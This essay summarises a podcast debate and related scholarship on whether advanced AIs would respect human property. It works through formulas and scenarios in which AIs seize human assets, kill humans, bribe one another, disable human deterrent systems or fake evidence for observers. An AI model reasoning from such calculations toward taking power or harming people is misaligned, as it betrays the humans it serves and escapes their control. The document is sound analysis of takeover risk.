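Guive Assadi argues that AIs would respect human property because each would fear losing its own. In episode 48 of his podcast *AXRP*, Daniel Filan gets him to explain who would fear whom. Assadi imagines a ranking with humans at the bottom and weak, middling and strong AIs above them, each doing a different kind of work. If the strong AIs took everything humans owned, the weak AIs would then be at the bottom.

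Filan objects that the strong AIs could choose to protect only those who are useful. The weak AIs still do work that others want, so the others gain by protecting them. Humans would do no such work, and the AIs could rob them without threatening anyone who did.

Assadi replies that the weak AIs won't have jobs forever. Newer AIs will make them obsolete, and they will then be in the same position as the humans, still owning what they have earned but no longer useful. A rule that lets others take everything from the useless is therefore bad for any AI that expects to become obsolete.

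The argument has three premises:

1. AIs that are useful today will become obsolete.
2. They will still have something to lose when that happens.
3. If AIs rob humans now, stronger AIs are more likely to rob obsolete AIs later.

Premise 1 fails if AI progress stops. Assadi thinks that AIs could become obsolete even then, because fashions change and the AI that is best at making one kind of toy may not be best at making the next. The premise also fails if AIs can keep upgrading themselves, but Assadi asks why humans couldn't then be upgraded too. Filan answers that designers can build an AI to be easy to upgrade, whereas evolution didn't build brains that way. If he is right, humans might be the only ones who stay obsolete, and AIs would have little to fear from a rule that protects only those who are useful.

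Premise 2 depends on what an AI wants. Suppose it only wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. It loses nothing if a better paperclip maker takes over its factories, so it needs protection only from AIs with other goals.

### When restraint works as insurance

Premise 3 is the hardest to judge, and a simple condition shows how much depends on it. Suppose AI B is deciding whether to adopt a rule against robbing the weak. Let p be the chance that B becomes weak, L what B would then lose if stronger AIs robbed it, and c what B gives up now by sparing humans. Let q be how much B's adopting the rule now raises the chance that stronger AIs will spare it later. Restraint pays if

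p × q × L > c.

If p is 0.3, L is 100 and c is 1, B gains overall if restraint raises its own chance of protection by more than about 3.3 percentage points (q above about 0.033). The table keeps L at 100 and varies the rest.

| Chance that B becomes weak (p) | What B gives up now (c) | Restraint pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.033 |
| 30% | 10 | 0.33 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
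| 1% | 1 | never pays |

Even a threshold as low as 0.033 could be missed, because q measures only the difference that B's own choice makes. If stronger AIs will protect obsolete AIs anyway, q is close to zero because B can rob humans today and still be protected later. It is also close to zero if stronger AIs will rob obsolete AIs regardless of what happened before, since B's restraint then achieves nothing.

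People already face a similar choice. Filan asks why humans kill pigs if they should worry that AIs will one day treat humans the same way. Assadi answers that pigs don't follow any rule against killing pigs. Assadi adds that most people have never thought about how future AIs might treat them, whereas AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. People who work on AI risk have thought about it, but Filan's impression is that most of them still eat meat. Perhaps they doubt that a superintelligence would care about their diet, which amounts to thinking that q is tiny.

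q would be much larger if later AIs checked what B had done before deciding how to treat it. Suppose every AI followed the rule "protect the weak, unless they robbed those who were weaker still". An AI that robbed humans would then lose its own protection when it became obsolete, so q would be close to 1. With L at 100 and c at 1, restraint would pay for any AI with more than about a 1 per cent chance of becoming weak. Pensions work in a roughly similar way, since each generation of workers supports the retired and expects the next generation to do the same.

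Such a rule can last once everyone expects it to, but if everyone expects there to be no rule, that can last too. B gains nothing by being the first to follow the rule if no later AI will check whether it did. The rule also breaks down if everyone knows which AIs will be the strongest, because those AIs would need no protection themselves. Cooperation breaks down in much the same way in a game with a known last round. This doesn't happen if each AI thinks it likely enough that a stronger one will come later.

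The more serious difficulty is that the rule could leave humans out. AIs could agree to protect any obsolete AI that had itself protected obsolete AIs. That agreement would give them all the insurance they needed, and sparing humans would add nothing to q.

### If the strongest AIs have nothing to fear

Some AIs might be so far ahead that they never expect to become obsolete. Assadi suggests that they would still refrain from robbing humans, to avoid a strike by weaker AIs. In an example from Filan, the strongest AIs do 60 per cent of all work, weaker AIs do 40 per cent and humans do none. If the strongest AIs robbed the humans, the weaker AIs might refuse to work, or might demand higher wages because they could no longer count on keeping what they earned.

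Filan points out that the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers, whereas human conquerors could never put copies of themselves into the bodies of the people they conquered. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs could wreck their computers first, since computers are easier to destroy than land. He adds that small AIs may always be best suited to simple, repetitive work, in which case the strongest AIs would have to replace the ones they had killed.

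These replies explain why the weaker AIs would be safe, but humans would be safe only if the weaker AIs struck on their behalf before losing anything themselves. The strongest AIs could try to prevent such a strike by guaranteeing the weaker ones' property, or by offering them a share of what the humans had owned.

### Property as a point of coordination

Property is useful only if people mostly agree on who owns what. Game theorists call an arrangement a "focal point" if people settle on it because each expects the others to. Assadi argues that existing property law would be the focal point for AIs that had spent years earning and owning things under it. That law also covers humans, even if they no longer do useful work and live entirely on what they own.

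Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and could win any war that followed. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next. Filan gives other reasons: Alaskans produce things, would put up a fight, and are in much the same position as other Americans. Perhaps none of this would be true of humans in a world run by AIs.

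Assadi also cites Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories after 1917. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60 per cent. But the country was also in a civil war, and the government was taking property from people whose work it needed. If AIs robbed only owners who did no work, output would not fall unless the AIs became afraid for their own property.

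In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein give an example of how that fear can spread. They quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of many merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants couldn't recover debts from anyone the Inquisition had imprisoned, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchants. The damage spread because the victims were part of a network of credit. Humans who owned shares in AI-run firms, or had lent them money, would also be part of such a network, while those who owned only their homes and farms would be easier to rob without disturbing anyone else.

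Assadi accepts that his argument works only if AIs would lose more by abandoning the existing system than they would gain. Suppose humans own a share h of all property, and taking it carries a chance s of a collapse in which AIs lose half of what they already own. AIs should hold back if

s × ½ × (1 − h) > h.

If humans own 1 per cent of property, AIs should hold back from taking it whenever the chance of collapse is above about 2 per cent. If humans own 20 per cent, the chance must be above 50 per cent, and if they own more than a third, even certain collapse wouldn't deter AIs. Human property would therefore be safest once AIs owned nearly everything, and most at risk earlier, if AIs became able to take it while humans still owned a lot.

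### Three other places to draw the line

AIs could also settle on a narrower system of property that leaves humans out. Assadi considers three.

If one AI overtook everyone else, it might recognise only its own property. No other agent would be left to draw lessons from what it did, and Assadi concedes that his argument would then fail. This could happen if AI research done by AIs set off an explosion in capability. Progress would speed up if each doubling of total research effort doubled the efficiency of AI software more than once, and would fizzle out if it did so less than once. In January 2026, Assadi thought recent progress was about equally likely to be above or below that threshold. But developers had been adding chips and data at the same time, and there would be little time to do that during an explosion, so he put the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10 per cent.

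AIs that are extremely good at coordinating might protect only one another. Assadi compares them to Amazon, which is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on the beach but doesn't take his stock. Humans don't trade with ants, but he thinks that is because ants can't understand an offer. Filan suspects that humans lack some abilities as important as language, since it would be a strange coincidence if humans had them all. Assadi replies that AIs with one such ability would have to worry about AIs with the next.

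The ice-cream seller is a weaker example than he looks, because a state much stronger than Amazon protects him. His case shows that traders with very different abilities can share a legal system when somebody enforces it, but not that Amazon would leave him alone if nobody enforced the law.

AIs might also adopt a rule that protects all AIs and no humans. Assadi says that most natural ways of dividing the world don't lead to war, and that humans would make this one more tempting by denying AIs rights. Slave revolts have sometimes ended in massacres of free people, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French who remained there. AIs that owned property would have less of a shared grievance, but they wouldn't need one to choose this rule. The line between AIs and humans is easy to see, apart from unusual cases such as digital copies of human brains, and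 no AI would put its own property at risk by accepting the rule.

Assadi is right that conquerors have seldom taken everything. The Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn their farms into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the farmers instead. After the conquest of Mexico, the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, which made the country easier to govern. But in both cases the conquerors spared people who were useful to them, so these examples fit Filan's idea of drawing the line at usefulness better than a general respect for property.

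A small group of AIs might not need human law. In episode *44* of the podcast, Filan asks Salib whether reputation could replace contracts. Salib answers that it can in small, close communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly, but that a complex economy needs law. An economy of millions of AIs would probably be complex enough to need law, but four superintelligences would be a small, close community and could agree among themselves who owned what without keeping any rule that covered humans.

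### Safety through trade

Salib and Goldstein also want AIs to have the rights to own property, make contracts and sue. But they expect these rights to keep humans safe through trade, which doesn't depend on third parties drawing lessons from anyone's behavior. In their model, humans and an AI with different goals each do best by attacking first, because each expects the other to attack. Once they can make enforceable deals, peace becomes worth more to both, because they can keep trading as long as neither destroys the other.

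Humans might have something to sell even if AIs were better at every task. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to discover prime numbers and is short of computer chips. It could maintain its own servers, but that would take computing time away from finding primes. Humans don't need chips to live, so the AI gains by hiring them to maintain the servers and giving them something else in return, such as a vaccine formula.

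If the AI is short of energy instead, humans compete with it for what it needs most. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then do best to seize the power supply and let humans starve. More generally, they say property rights for AIs won't make humans safe if humans have nothing to offer. Assadi disagrees and thinks human property would be secure even if human work were worthless. Trade protects humans only while they are useful, so it can't replace a rule that protects the weak.

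### Observers that no one has met

Even an AI that had overtaken everyone on Earth might not be the strongest in the universe. It could one day meet AIs built by aliens, or discover that it was in a simulation and being watched by the simulators. Some of these AIs or simulators might punish an AI that had destroyed its creators. Sparing humans would use only a tiny part of its resources, and killing them would be irreversible, so the AI might spare them as a precaution, a policy called "preserving progenitors".

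Suppose again that leaving humans the solar system means giving up one part in 100 billion of what the AI owns, and that the AI sees a 1 per cent chance of meeting an observer that could take everything from it. Under the insurance condition, the AI then gains from restraint as long as q is above one in a billion.

Because the threshold is so low, the AI's choice depends almost entirely on whether q is positive or negative. Simulators might be looking for AIs that eliminate possible rivals. Alien AIs might prefer to deal with an AI that had no humans around who could side against them. If the AI thought observers like these were even slightly more likely than kind ones, the same calculation could favor killing humans.

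Assadi raises a problem for any bargain with unknown beings: one can always imagine another being that wants the opposite. Filan thinks that some beings are more likely than others. Evolution probably shaped many civilisations in roughly similar ways, and he sees no obvious reason why it would produce ones that set out to punish cooperation. But the observers that matter here may be AIs, and those that had killed their own creators would have little reason to punish another AI for doing the same. An AI that knows it didn't turn out as its makers intended also has some evidence that other AIs commonly don't either.

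Observers might not care about humans. Governments sometimes object to how other governments treat animals, but they rarely choose whom to deal with on that basis. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice over whaling, but the two countries remained close partners.

Killing humans is irreversible, which gives an uncertain AI a reason to wait. If it spared them and later learned that observers preferred ruthlessness, it could still kill them, but it couldn't undo the killing if it learned the opposite. This reason weakens as the AI learns more about which observers exist. It would also weaken if the AI could store enough information to recreate humans later.

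How an AI makes decisions also matters. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its actions bring about, so it would spare humans only if observers might find out and respond. Under other theories, an agent considers what its choice implies about similar agents elsewhere. An AI that followed one of these might reason that if it spares the weak, AIs that think like it will do so too, including some stronger ones. This is one way q could be well above zero even if nobody learns what the AI did. But it works only if those stronger AIs reason in much the same way and see sparing humans and sparing weaker AIs as the same choice.

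### The cosmic host

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, considers all such observers together. By "cosmic host" he means any beings whose preferences prevail at the largest scale, whether simulators, alien civilisations, superintelligences or gods. He thinks a host probably exists because there are several independent ways it could. For example, an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

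Members of the host might share norms because they deal with one another directly or because each can predict what the others would do. A new superintelligence could have a selfish reason to follow these norms if its treatment depended on them. Bostrom expects it would also be better than humans at working out what the norms were.

However, he doesn't say they would include a rule about how AIs treat their creators. He warns that caring only about the welfare of humans and other life on Earth may be objectionable. The host's norms might give more weight to members with more power, which would leave humans with very little. And the host may care most about whether a new AI is cooperative, which could depend on how easily its goals are satisfied.

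Bostrom describes a case in which the host would prefer that humans fail to give an AI human values. If such failures nearly always produce AIs with the same goal, and the host consists mostly of AIs with that goal, it would welcome another one. If failures instead produce AIs with competing goals, the host might prefer an AI with human values, because humans are fairly easy to satisfy. Most people, for example, would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of 100.

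Humans could try to influence what an AI expects from such observers. The proposed message would ask aliens to favour AIs that had treated their creators well, and promise that humans would do the same. If humans sent it to the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, a reply would take about 5 million years to arrive, and until then an AI on Earth couldn't be sure that nobody had listened.

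Critics doubt that anyone so far away could detect the signal, and think older civilisations nearby would already know what was happening on Earth. The promise is also hard to believe, because humans could keep it only if they still had power or had a powerful AI on their side. An AI on Earth would know this too, so the message might not raise q by much.

### Who would punish an AI that robbed humans

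A rule against robbing humans needs someone to enforce it. Human courts can enforce small contracts with AIs, but Salib points out that they couldn't enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, since no judge would be left. Assadi suggests that AIs might police one another to protect the property system. He thinks the United States should have policed settlers in the same way, by stopping them from entering Cherokee land. Filan replies that it would have been hard for the country to police its own president.

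If there were only a few powerful AIs, shunning one would be a large loss to the others. With four AIs, each of the three judging an offender would lose a third of its partners by shunning it. The offender could also bribe the judges. Suppose it takes land from humans that is worth 12 to the AIs and offers each judge a quarter. Each judge can then gain 3 by accepting, or lose a valuable partner by refusing to deal with the offender. If the victim were another AI, it could offer the judges something in return for help, but humans with nothing to offer couldn't match the bribe.

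The AIs could respond by condemning anyone who accepted a share, much as stern judging condemns those who help a bad recipient. This might work if each AI expected the others to refuse. But if all four took a share, nobody would be left to object. Having at least one AI that cared about humans for their own sake would help, because it would be willing to lose some trade to protect them. If it also controlled something the others couldn't replace, its refusal to deal with an offender might be enough.

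Each judge in a larger group loses less by shunning one offender, but the group is also more likely to contain one. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5 per cent chance of robbing humans, perhaps because it seems a little worthwhile at the time, and that others have less reason to hold back once one has started. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one AI starts is about 2 per cent with four AIs and 39 per cent with 100. The judges would have to act before others joined in.

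Humans might also prepare a punishment of their own. Salib and Goldstein mention the possibility of an automatic system that would destroy resources valuable to AIs if AIs seized control. With such a system, humans would no longer be too weak to punish a takeover, at least until the AIs found a way to disable it. The system could also go off by mistake.

### How little "protection" might guarantee

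A rule that protected human property would do nothing for people who didn't own any, and it might not do much for those who owned a little. If AIs could use land and energy far more productively than humans, they could bid up their prices until many people couldn't afford food or heating, all without breaking the rule.

The rule also might not stop AIs from taking most of what humans own. Assadi describes Jefferson's policy toward Native Americans as a partly forced sale that would have left tribes with perhaps a tenth of their land. He considers the policy economically rational but doesn't claim it was just. He thinks humans may also lose some property in future wars. He puts the chance of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

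A rule meant to impress distant observers might guarantee humans even less, because an AI might satisfy those observers by keeping a few thousand people alive in poor conditions or by faking the evidence.

AIs that wanted insurance would also design the rule around what a weakened AI needs, which may be very different from what humans need. An obsolete AI might not mind if others switched it off, as long as they kept a copy they could run again. Salib recalls Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying the company would put its old model GPT-4 on a hard drive for future historians. If AIs thought this was a decent way to treat one of their own, they might think that keeping a detailed enough recording of humanity would satisfy the rule.
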